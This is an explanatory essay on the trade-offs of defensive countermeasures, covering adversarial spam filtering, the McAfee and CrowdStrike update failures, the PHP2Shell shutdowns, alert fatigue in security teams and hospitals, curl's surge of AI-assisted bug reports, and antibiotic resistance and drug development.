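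The researchers tested both filters on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The spammer could add up to 20 words to a message or replace up to 20 with synonyms. These are the results when blocking a legitimate message carried ten times the penalty of delivering spam:

| Spammer's changes | Filter | Spam delivered | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
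| None | Ordinary | 94 | 2 |
| Added words | Ordinary | 481 | 2 |
| Added words | Expects changes | 93 | 0 |
| Synonyms | Ordinary | 408 | 2 |
| Synonyms | Expects changes | 164 | 1 |

When the spammer added words to the messages, all of the spam got past the ordinary filter, but the new filter did as well as if the spammer had changed nothing. The new filter also blocked less legitimate mail, because if spammers nearly always disguise their messages, an undisguised message that looks a bit like spam is probably legitimate.

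Dalvi and colleagues raised the penalty for blocking a legitimate message from 10 to 1,000. The ordinary filter then blocked one legitimate message instead of two, but it delivered 165 of the unaltered spam messages instead of 94.

The new filter did so well partly because its designers knew exactly what changes the spammer could make and how much each change would reduce his net gain. The spammer was also assumed to know the ordinary filter's word probabilities. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call this assumption unrealistic, but they also show that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about some common kinds of filter to get past them. Fawcett (2004), in *“In vivo” spam filtering*, objects more generally that researchers tend to treat spam as a fixed collection of texts, even though real spam keeps changing.

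When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting in the added-words version, the contest never settled. The spammer used the most innocent-looking words until the filter began treating them as signs of spam, then dropped them, and they began to look innocent again. A rule against such a word would have become harmful soon after it was useful, once the spammer stopped using the word.

### How large providers filter now

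Large mail providers still analyse the text of a message, but they also consider who sent it. Gmail combines neural networks with users' spam reports, the sender's record and checks that a message comes from the domain it names. Since 2024 Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to pass these checks, offer one-click unsubscribing and keep the rate of spam reports below 0.3%.

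In 2023 Google introduced RETVec, a method that converts text into numbers so that a word and its disguised spellings have similar values. Google reported that RETVec increased spam detection in Gmail by 38% and reduced false positives by 19.4%. A countermeasure that covers more attack variants can therefore reduce both missed attacks and false positives, whereas moving the detection threshold reduces one but increases the other.

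Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Providers publish much less about the legitimate mail they block. In 2015 Google said that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. At that rate, someone who receives 20 legitimate messages a day would lose fewer than four a year. The true number could be higher, because Google can't easily learn about misfiled messages that recipients never look for.

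### How small errors add up

Filtering rules that each block very little legitimate mail can together block a noticeable share of it. If a defender has 500 rules that each block 0.01% of legitimate mail, and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, of that mail. Someone who receives 20 legitimate messages a day would lose roughly one a day.

The total reaches its maximum of 5% only if no two rules flag the same legitimate message. If the rules fall into 50 groups of ten, and the rules in each group flag exactly the same legitimate messages, the total is 0.5%. If all 500 rules flag the same messages, it is 0.01%.

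Countermeasures also do the most harm to legitimate users whose messages resemble attacks. When rules against fake pharmacies block legitimate mail, it will mostly be mail from real pharmacies. If pharmacies send 1% of all legitimate mail, and a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate mail, all of it from pharmacies, then they lose half their messages even though the overall error rate looks low.

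Old rules need expiry dates because they keep causing false positives after the spam they were written for has disappeared. If losing a legitimate message is as bad as delivering 99 spam messages, a rule is worth keeping only while it stops more than 99 spam messages for each legitimate one it blocks. Messages that another rule would have blocked don't count. A rule that stops 2,000 spam messages a day and blocks two legitimate ones is worth keeping, but not once the spam campaign has ended and it stops only 50 a day while still blocking two legitimate ones.

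Suppose a defender adds ten spam rules a week, each of which independently blocks 0.01% of legitimate mail. Together, the rules block 5.1% of legitimate mail after a year and 23% after five years. If each rule expires after 13 weeks, there are never more than 130 rules, and the share of legitimate mail blocked never exceeds 1.3%. Spammers could reuse an old campaign once the rule against it has expired, so the defender should keep a copy of each expired rule and restore it if the campaign returns, as ClamAV does with its retired signatures.

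Some antivirus products already had a form of expiry. McAfee's emergency signature files, called EXTRA.DAT, expired after a fixed period because the regular daily update was supposed to replace them. A reader's comment at Krebs on Security (2010) quotes two McAfee pages, one giving this period as 14 days and the other as 30.

### Two updates that disabled the computers they protected

On 21 April 2010 McAfee released a signature file meant to detect a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. On computers running a common version of Windows XP, the signature file also matched svchost.exe, which Windows needs to run. McAfee's software tried to remove or quarantine svchost.exe, and the computers lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly.

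McAfee's tests should have caught this conflict, but they missed it because an engineer had recently altered the test environment to match the computers of a government defence customer, and nobody had restored the standard version. This explanation comes from Jason's (2010) *Follow-up*, a technician's account of a briefing by another McAfee engineer.

McAfee estimated that the file had affected less than 0.5% of its business customers. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* cites outside guesses that up to 300,000 computers were affected, and an estimate that each would take 30 minutes to repair. Repairing 300,000 computers would therefore take 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of work for one person. According to CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem*, about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating emergency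 patients without traumatic injuries, and Kentucky's state police had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars.

McAfee released a corrected file the same day, but the affected computers often couldn't receive it. According to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, the tool that companies used to manage updates centrally had probably spread the bad file faster, and it couldn't undo the damage because the computers were no longer on the network. AFP's *McAfee* (2010) reports that McAfee promised extra checks for any release that affects critical system files. Jason adds that the company planned three rounds of testing and a laboratory where customers could have updates tested on copies of their standard computers.

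Fourteen years later, an update from CrowdStrike did far more damage. New versions of CrowdStrike's Windows program, the Falcon sensor, went to the company's own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that updates to the rules for recognising new attack techniques skipped these stages because they were meant for responding quickly.

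CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch in a type of rule that CrowdStrike added to the sensor in February 2024. The definition of the rule type listed 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The first rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value in that field. The sensor tried to read past the end of its list of values, and because it runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

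CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the rule because the checker was also written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had reached about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was under 1% of all Windows devices, but the outage grounded flights, took television channels off the air and disrupted banks and hospitals, as Fortune (2024) reported. It took ten days to bring about 99% of the sensors back online.

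CrowdStrike then corrected the number of fields and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It also began testing every new rule on the part of the sensor that interprets it, releasing rules in stages, and letting customers choose when to receive them.

McAfee's signature mistook a harmless file for a virus, while CrowdStrike's rule crashed the program that read it, regardless of how accurately the rule would have detected attacks. A rule can therefore have a low false-positive rate in testing and still be unsafe to release.

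### Shutting down in advance: the PHP emergency

In October 2026 many defenders chose to interrupt their own services. Researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that the security company Calif found the first signs in August with OpenAI's support, and that PHP's maintainers planned to release the patch on 22 October. After news of the flaws leaked on the 20th, the maintainers moved the release up by a day.

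Until the patch came out, website owners could either accept the risk or close their sites. More than 30 British government services went offline, as did government sites in the Netherlands, Germany, Belgium and France. TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* also lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the sites that shut down or restricted what users could do.

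Some administrators looked for milder measures. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collected suggestions such as turning off a feature that tracks uploads, or blocking every request in the format browsers use to send files, which would have stopped legitimate users from uploading anything. One of PHP's developers warned that only the patch would really solve the problem.

Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempts to use the flaws before the patch was available, and Amazon found one from 17 October, three days before the leak. But the expected wave of break-ins didn't follow. Hunt (2026) writes in *Weekly Update 527* that it took days to find a single breach reliably traced to the flaws. Hunt doubts that the strong response is the reason, because a huge number of neglected sites had no one to protect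 them and seemed to survive too.

This is a good argument against the idea that shutdowns prevented a catastrophe, but weaker evidence that any particular shutdown was a mistake. Attackers have more to gain from a government service than from an abandoned blog, and some break-ins may not have come to light yet. The owners also had to decide before they knew the outcome. If closing a site for six hours costs $60,000 and a break-in would cost $5 million, closing is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in during those hours is above 1.2%, and on 20 October nobody could have shown that the chance was lower.

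### Testing, staged release and rollback

Defenders can limit accidental harm to legitimate users by testing a countermeasure on legitimate samples, releasing it in stages and preparing to withdraw it. Each step has a drawback, and the first two leave users unprotected for longer.

Testing on legitimate samples can prevent the harm, but finding rare errors takes many samples. To be 95% confident that a rule blocks less than 0.01% of legitimate mail, a defender has to test it on about 30,000 legitimate messages without an error. The requirement grows with the number of rules. If 500 rules together may block no more than 0.1% of legitimate mail, each can block only 0.0002% on average, and checking that takes 1.5 million messages. A computer can do this quickly for email, but antivirus companies, like the makers of patches, can't test every program their customers use.

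Staged release, which sends an update to a small group first, catches some of the errors that tests miss. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1% of the affected computers and noticed the crashes before continuing, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But everyone else has to wait for protection, so the best delay depends on how fast the attack is spreading.

Suppose a company protects 10 million computers, and one update in 10,000 disables every computer that receives it. If the company releases each update to everyone at once, an update disables 1,000 computers on average. Releasing it to 1% first and waiting a day reduces this to 10. If the attack that the update blocks hits one unprotected computer in a million each hour, it will hit about 240 of the waiting computers that day. Assuming an attack does as much harm as a disabled computer, the delay is worthwhile. If the attack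 is ten times as fast, a day's delay leads to about 2,400 attacks and does more harm than good, but a two-hour delay leads to only about 200. Two hours would be enough to notice computers crashing, but probably not to discover that an update blocks a program people use once a month.

Customers can also delay updates. McAfee's faulty file came out at 6 a.m. in California, and Jason thinks many organisations on the West Coast avoided the fault because they hadn't installed the file before the news spread. The engineer recommended waiting and letting others discover the problems. Jason points out that this stops working if everybody does it. A company that releases updates in stages avoids this problem because it decides who gets them first.

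Rollback adds no delay before release, but it helps only where the damage is reversible. CrowdStrike's withdrawal protected computers that hadn't yet received the update but did little for those that had already crashed. McAfee couldn't even withdraw its file quickly, because copies had spread to many servers. But a mail provider can move wrongly filtered messages back to the inbox if it kept them. Defenders can therefore use a new, poorly tested rule more safely if it only labels or quarantines suspicious items at first.

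Staged release is riskier for patches than for spam rules, because the first people to receive a patch can study it to find the flaw. PHP's maintainers gave their patch in advance to Chainguard, a software distributor, so that its customers could update as soon as the flaws became public. Chainguard published the corrected software more than six hours before the official release, so attackers could study the fix while most website owners still had nothing to install.

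## Keeping the people who respond from wearing out

Testing countermeasures and releasing them in stages protects users, but someone has to run the tests, watch for crashes and decide when to withdraw a bad update. The same people often read alarms and answer bug reports too, and they can wear out in several ways.

*Overload* means that more work arrives than people can do. An organisation can measure it by comparing arrivals with completed work, or by recording hours. *Alert fatigue* means that people pay less attention to each alert as they receive more of them, even when they have plenty of time. To measure it, researchers must compare responses to similar alerts at different volumes and check which alerts deserved a response. *Security fatigue* is a reluctance to deal with security, and *patch fatigue* is a reluctance to deal with updates. Researchers mostly study these through interviews,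 because a late update could mean that someone was unwilling or just busy. The 2025 drop in the share of exploited flaws that organisations fixed could likewise reflect overload, patch fatigue or both.

### Why most alarms are false

Because nearly all software is harmless, behavioural malware detectors can raise far more false alarms than true ones. In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that network monitoring has the same problem. He imagined a small office network that records a million events a day. It faces two attempted intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in about ten events, so 20 events in the million are malicious. Suppose a detector flags 99% of malicious events and 0.1% of harmless ones:

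- 20 × 0.99 gives about 20 true alarms.
- 999,980 × 0.001 gives about 1,000 false alarms.

Only about 2% of the alarms are real. Catching every malicious event would barely raise that share, but lowering the false-positive rate to 0.001% would leave about 10 false alarms a day, and two-thirds of all alarms would then be real.

Easily produced variants can raise or lower this percentage. If attackers caused ten times as many malicious events, about 17% of the alarms would be real, so each alarm would deserve more attention. But if the defender responded by adding ten new rules that each flag a different 0.01% of harmless events, those rules would together raise another 1,000 false alarms a day.

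Axelsson thought that people would stop trusting a detector if even half its alarms were false. His arithmetic is solid, but he based this claim about people on studies of power stations, factories and ships, because nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security. He also mentions old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during business hours, when guards are used to false alarms. Unlike a faulty machine in a factory, an attacker can exploit fatigue.

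### What security analysts report

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's alarms, and interviewed 21 people from seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and it mostly refers to what another interviewee called benign triggers, where the detector correctly finds what it was built to find but the explanation is harmless. One customer sold drop tables, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off, since real attackers use that command too. Some analysts also passed doubtful alarms on to customers because they were afraid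 of missing an attack.

An earlier interview study, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), found that analysts didn't consider false positives a major problem. The two studies' findings may differ partly because analysts mean different things by a false positive, and some don't count benign triggers. Both studies rely on what people said about their work, and Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through senior managers, who may have chosen teams that were coping well.

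There is less evidence on how well analysts perform. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 SOC staff made the right decision on 83% of alarms but rarely gave a correct justification. To show that fatigue causes errors, researchers would have to compare the same analysts on quiet and busy days.

Surveys by security companies are weaker evidence still. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports one by Vectra, which sells threat detection. Hundreds of security workers blamed false alarms for burnout and missed threats. The survey is reasonable evidence that many of them are frustrated, but they could only guess how many attacks they had missed, and Vectra benefits if they are unhappy with their current tools.

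### Measurements from hospitals

The best measurements of alert fatigue come from medicine, because hospital and clinic software records each alert and what the doctor did next. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccines, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

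Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. By this estimate, a clinician who gets three more reminders per visit than a colleague would accept each about a third as often. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference.

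These are comparisons between clinicians, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. For example, clinicians with sicker patients get more reminders and have more to deal with in each visit. The researchers adjusted for how many illnesses the patients had, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Clinicians did not become less responsive to six new reminders over the following months, which suggests that the number of alerts matters more than how long people have seen them. But Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so the question is still open.

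In earlier studies, doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Overriding a useless alert is the right decision, so these rates are not a reliable measure of fatigue, though they are often used as one. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that only 7.3% of the medication alerts it examined were clinically appropriate, so a doctor who overrode them all would have been right more than nine times out of ten.

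Doctors responded inappropriately to about 6% of all alerts. In nearly two-thirds of those cases the alert was appropriate, which means doctors responded badly to roughly half of the appropriate alerts. You couldn't have seen this from an override rate of 90%, because the rate would look the same whether doctors were ignoring the useless alerts or the useful ones.

### Weariness among ordinary users

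The evidence on security fatigue is much thinner. NIST's *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* describes interviews in which most participants felt overwhelmed by security decisions. The researchers concluded that this can lead people to avoid decisions, choose the easiest option or fail to follow security rules. CyberScoop's *NIST study warns on cyber ‘security fatigue’* adds that the interviewers asked the 40 participants no questions about fatigue, so they are less likely to have prompted the complaints. But 40 people can't represent the whole population. The interviews took place in early 2011 and the results came out in 2016, according to eWeek's *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online* (2016).

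*Security fatigue*, a smaller study, found similar weariness among 12 data specialists at a large financial company. Unlike Ancker and colleagues' study of alerts, neither study measured how people's behaviour changed as demands increased. More updates plausibly make people less willing to install them, but these interviews can't show how large the effect is.

### Better bug reports made more work

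The curl project used to pay people who reported vulnerabilities, and in 2025 it received a flood of worthless reports written with AI. According to the Linux news site LWN, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, first made reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts the next day, and shaming them publicly helped only somewhat. The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026.

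By spring the bad reports had nearly disappeared. Ending the payments may have helped, but better AI models were probably the main reason. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, had noticed the same change. The share of curl's reports that described real vulnerabilities recovered to about 15% or 16%, at least as high as in 2024, and more of the remaining reports identified ordinary bugs.

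The number of reports rose at the same time. By May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times as many as in 2024, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). On one day that month it received 18, as many as it had received over two months two years earlier (Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*).

Valid reports take more work than invalid ones, because the maintainers have to write a patch, find out which versions are affected and publish an advisory. Suppose a project receives 40 reports a month, and it takes one hour to reject an invalid report and ten to deal with a valid one. The team needs 58 hours a month if 5% of the reports are valid, and 94 if 15% are. It also can't save time by skimming, as it could when nearly every report was invalid. Fixes can also bring in more reports, because researchers now use AI to check each newly published fix for omissions and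 to look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code.

Stenberg, who already worked about 50 hours a week, wrote in May that he was working more than ever and that his wife had expressed concern about it for the first time. He was also worried about his colleagues. This is a personal account, but the rise in reports supports it. He describes overload. The maintainers had so much to do because they were still paying attention to the reports.

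In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once, at the project's request. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were real vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was completely wrong, with a suggested patch that would have introduced the flaw it described. The model was therefore good at finding mistakes in the code but poor at judging which were dangerous, although curl had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

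### Fewer alerts and automated triage

The best-supported remedy for alert fatigue is to remove useless alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, describes a hospital whose software produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After the hospital withdrew and redesigned the system, there were 75% fewer alerts, and staff accepted more of them. If the new system kept all the significant alerts, about a third of its alerts would be significant, up from 8%.

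Removing repeats is an easy place to start. In Ancker and colleagues' data, about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats. If repetition causes lower acceptance, removing them all would raise the acceptance rate from about one reminder in five to one in three. But some alerts prevent harm, so a hospital has to be careful about which it removes. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users in the Design* cites a hospital where new dosing alerts cut the rate of tenfold dosing errors from 5% to 3%. It also notes there is little evidence on how many irrelevant alerts doctors can tolerate.

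A defender can also have software triage the alarms first and pass on only the suspicious ones. If software closed 95% of the false alarms among the 1,020 a day on Axelsson's network, but also 5% of the true ones, analysts would have about 70 left to read each day. More than a quarter of those would be true, but analysts would miss one true alarm a day that the software had closed.

That drawback may be more serious than it looks. A tired analyst's mistakes are somewhat random, but software tends to make the same mistake every time, so an attacker who finds a variant whose alarms the software closes can keep using it. Analysts could check a sample of the closed alarms, but reading 50 of the 950 each day, they would need about two weeks to have an even chance of finding one that was wrongly closed.

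Software may also lack information that an analyst could get by asking a colleague. One team interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues traced a surge of strange network traffic to a new security tool that nobody had told them about. Training the software on analysts' past decisions wouldn't fully solve this, especially if analysts often make the right decision for the wrong reason.

### Rest, limits on intake and money

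There is little direct evidence for the common suggestion of rotating people between alarm duty and other work. Ancker and colleagues' results suggest that seeing fewer patients would not by itself make clinicians more attentive to bad alerts. However, the number of patients per year is a crude measure of workload and doesn't reflect how tired someone is at the end of a shift. In a SOC, rotation also gives analysts less time to learn what is normal on a particular network.

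Curl accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, to give its maintainers a rest. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, says the maintainers felt relief within days and had time again for features, documentation and holidays. No emergency occurred. They had expected a flood of reports when they reopened, but only seven came in the first week, one of which was a real vulnerability of low severity (*[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*). At the earlier rate, more than 30 would have come in during the pause. Some people who found flaws in July may have lost interest or kept the flaws to themselves.

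By October the maintainers again felt close to their limit, so they moved reports of minor flaws into public view. A pause can also delay a serious report. On 15 September curl received a report of a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a computer uploading files to it. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the report had been sent in early July, it would have gone unread for a month. Curl has had about one flaw this serious every two years since 2021, so a one-month pause at a random time would have had roughly a 4% chance of delaying such a report. The chance is probably higher now that so many people are searching with AI.

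A more lasting way to limit intake is to change what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg writes that AI models try strange combinations of curl's many options, of which there are almost infinitely many, and report anything unexpected. Curl now treats more of these reports as ordinary bugs if the problem is unlikely to affect anyone in practice. Maintainers can settle many reports with one such rule, and users have fewer CVEs to respond to. But maintainers can't dismiss every low-severity vulnerability, because the reporter can appeal and another organisation may then issue the CVE number. Leaving a problem classed as an ordinary bug also carries a security risk. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, commented on Stenberg's April post that an old, harmless bug can become exploitable when someone adds a new feature.

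Paying for more maintainers would address overload most directly, but curl has struggled to find the money. In June Stenberg thanked two new sponsors for $1,000 a month each (*[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*). If a full-time developer costs $120,000 a year, paying for one would take ten such sponsors. Paying customers still received support during the July pause, which gave other companies a reason to sign up, but none did.

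New maintainers also need time to learn the code, so it matters how long the surge will last. The HAProxy developer expects fewer reports once projects have cleared their old bugs. Stenberg is less sure, because the AI tools are still improving and new code keeps introducing flaws.

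## Slowing the spread of resistant variants: the case of antibiotics

Unlike a bug fix in curl, which normally lasts, an antibiotic can stop working even though the drug hasn't changed. Treatment kills vulnerable bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply, so a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic affects how well it will work for later patients. This gives defenders the unusual option of using a countermeasure less so that it lasts longer.

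### How resistance arises and spreads

Bacteria copy their DNA each time they divide, and the copies occasionally contain errors, or mutations. A few mutations happen to protect the bacterium against a drug. According to the US public health agency CDC (2019), a resistant bacterium may destroy the drug with an enzyme, pump it out, keep it from entering, or have an altered form of the part that the drug attacks.

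Bacteria also acquire resistance from one another. Small circles of DNA called plasmids can move between cells, viruses that infect bacteria can carry genes from one cell to another, and some bacteria take up DNA that dead cells have released. One plasmid can hold genes for resistance to several drugs, so a bacterium may become resistant to all of them at once, including drugs it has never encountered. Writers of computer viruses did something similar when they attached Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine to their own programs.

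Resistance can arise without any antibiotic, but using one selects for it. Suppose an infection consists of a billion bacteria, ten of which are resistant. If the drug kills all the others and the ten survivors double every hour, there will be a billion bacteria again after about 27 hours, all of them resistant. Usually the immune system destroys the few survivors first, which is why antibiotics often cure people even when some resistant cells are present.

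The drug also reaches bacteria that have nothing to do with the infection. A course of antibiotics for a chest infection selects for resistant bacteria in the gut, which may infect the same patient months later or pass to someone else. Courses prescribed for infections that don't need antibiotics create this selection pressure without helping the patient. The CDC estimated that US doctors' offices and emergency departments prescribe about 47 million such courses a year, about 30% of all the antibiotic courses they prescribe.

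### Why dates of first resistance mislead

Reviews of antibiotic resistance often list when each drug appeared and when someone first reported resistance to it:

| Drug | Discovery or introduction | First report of resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | Widely available in 1945 | 1940 |
| Streptomycin | Discovered in 1943 | 1946 |
| Chloramphenicol | Introduced in 1947 | 1950 |
| Vancomycin | Introduced in 1958 | 1988 |
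| Methicillin | Introduced in 1959 | 1961 |

The penicillin dates come from *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*, the vancomycin dates from *Advancements in alternative approaches to address antimicrobial resistance in bacterial pneumonia*, and the rest from *Phytochemicals as Antimicrobials*. Other reviews give different dates. *The Cell Wall, Cell Membrane and Virulence Factors of Staphylococcus aureus* dates penicillin's first medical use to 1944 and resistance to 1946. The 1940 date refers to an enzyme found in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, while the 1946 date refers to *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and blood infections. For the tetracyclines, one of these reviews dates the first resistance to 1948 and another to 1953.

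A first report of resistance also gives little information about how useful the drug still is. By 1948, more than half of the *S. aureus* samples at one centre were resistant to penicillin, according to *Using genomics to understand meticillin- and vancomycin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus infections*. By contrast, CDC knew of only 14 American cases of vancomycin-resistant *S. aureus* between 2002 and 2019, and had never documented spread between patients.

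The first report of resistance also does not show when it arose. Harkins and colleagues (2017) compared the genomes of early methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and estimated that the bacteria had acquired their resistance in the mid-1940s, more than a decade before methicillin existed. Heavy use of penicillin, the failing drug that methicillin was meant to replace, had probably selected for it.

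These lists seem to show that resistance now appears sooner after a drug's introduction than it used to. Witzany, Bonhoeffer and Rolff (2020), in *Is antimicrobial resistance evolution accelerating?*, tried to trace the dates to their original sources. They couldn't verify many of the dates for antibiotics, so they concluded that the available data don't support the trend. They could trace most of the dates for antifungal drugs, and the trend remained. Even there, laboratories may be finding resistance earlier because they look for it more, or newer drugs may resemble older ones, so that some microbes are already resistant when a drug arrives.

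### How many people die of resistant infections

Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimated that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were attributable to resistance and 4.71 million were associated with it. Associated deaths are those in which a resistant infection played a part. Attributable deaths are those that would not have happened if the same infections had been susceptible to the usual drugs. If 40 people with resistant infections die, but 30 of them would have died even if the bacteria had been susceptible, all 40 deaths are associated with resistance and ten are attributable to it. Attributable deaths better measure the harm caused by resistance itself, while associated deaths indicate how many lives preventing the infections could save.

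Deaths associated with antibiotic resistance rose only slightly, from 4.78 million in 1990 to 4.94 million in 2019. Increased resistance among the bacteria studied added about 675,000 deaths a year, and a larger and older population added about 2.5 million. But doctors prevented more infections and treated severe ones better, and the resulting fall in the death rate from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, offset nearly all of these added deaths.

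Naghavi and colleagues forecast that in 2050, 1.91 million deaths will be attributable to antibiotic resistance and 8.22 million will be associated with it. The forecast mostly extends past trends, but records from before 2000 are so sparse that the early trends rely heavily on modelling. The forecast could be too low because it doesn't allow for the emergence of new resistant pathogens. Most of the expected increase in deaths comes from population growth and ageing. The age-adjusted rate of attributable deaths is forecast to fall from 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 12.4 in 2050.

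A comment in the *Lancet*, quoted in GARDP's *Global trends and projections in antimicrobial resistance* (2025), disputes the researchers' interpretation of their results. It treats the steep rise in deaths as a sign that the world has reached a tipping point, and warns that prevention and stewardship could bring diminishing returns. The falling age-adjusted rate counts against a tipping point, at least within this forecast. A second comment, by Selvaraj and colleagues, is harder to answer because it stresses the uncertainty of the estimates and the lack of data, as described in AMR Insights' *Global trends and projections in antimicrobial resistance* (2025).

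An earlier and more famous forecast was based on much weaker evidence. A review commissioned by the British government warned in 2014 that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050. de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016), in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, found that the forecast apparently assumed an initial rise in resistance of 40 percentage points and a doubling of infections, with no data to support either. The review estimated infections outside the bloodstream using ratios from two small studies, one with 12 relevant bloodstream infections and the other with four.

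The share of resistant samples in a laboratory can overstate how common resistance is, because it depends on which patients are tested. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 infections are resistant. A hospital that tests every patient will find 10% resistance. If it tests only the 200 patients who didn't get better on the first drug, and these include all 100 with resistant infections, it will find 50%. The same caution applies to the WHO figure that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections resists standard treatment, which Iraola Iribarren cites in *Antimicrobial resistance is outpacing the industry’s efforts to fight it, report finds*.

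### Why few companies develop antibiotics

For a while, chemists found new antibiotics about as fast as the old ones stopped working. Companies brought more than 20 classes of antibiotics to market between the 1940s and 1962, but none between 1962 and 2000, according to *Bacterial Natural Product Drug Discovery for New Antibiotics*.

The supply of new antibiotics is still thin. WHO's *Antimicrobial resistance* reports that the number of antibacterial drugs in clinical development fell from 97 in 2023 to 90 in 2025. Over that period, regulators approved four drugs and developers withdrew ten, according to CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics*. Only 15 of the 90 count as innovative under the criteria in WHO's *Analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2025), which include a new chemical class, a new target in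 the bacterium, a new way of working, and no known cross-resistance (resistance to an existing drug that also protects against the new one). For ten of the 15, the available data can't rule out cross-resistance. Only five of the 90 work against any of the bacteria that WHO ranks as most critical.

Large companies have cut back even more. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Thin pipeline, high stakes* (2026) counts 60 projects at the large research-based companies it follows, down 35% from 92 five years earlier. This count covers all antimicrobials, so it is not directly comparable with WHO's. Much of the early research now happens at firms with fewer than 50 employees, which have little money in reserve if a trial fails.

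One reason is that using a new antibiotic sparingly reduces its sales. Suppose a course sells for $1,000. If doctors prescribe a million courses a year, the company takes in $1 billion. If they reserve the drug for patients whom nothing else can help and prescribe only 20,000 courses, it takes in $20 million, which may not cover manufacturing and safety monitoring. Much of the benefit of holding the drug back may also come after the patent expires, when other companies can sell it. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April.

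Governments can remove this conflict by paying for a drug's availability instead of the quantity used. Under Britain's subscription model, the health service pays a company a fixed annual fee. The Pasteur Act would introduce a similar model in the United States, but the Access to Medicine Foundation noted that Congress had yet to pass it.

AI could make it cheaper for defenders to find new antibiotics. *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues, 2025) describes using AI to generate more than 36 million possible compounds and making 24 of them. Seven killed bacteria selectively, and two of these worked in mice, one against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and the other against MRSA. But companies still have to pay for trials in people, and they will still earn little from a drug that doctors hold in reserve.

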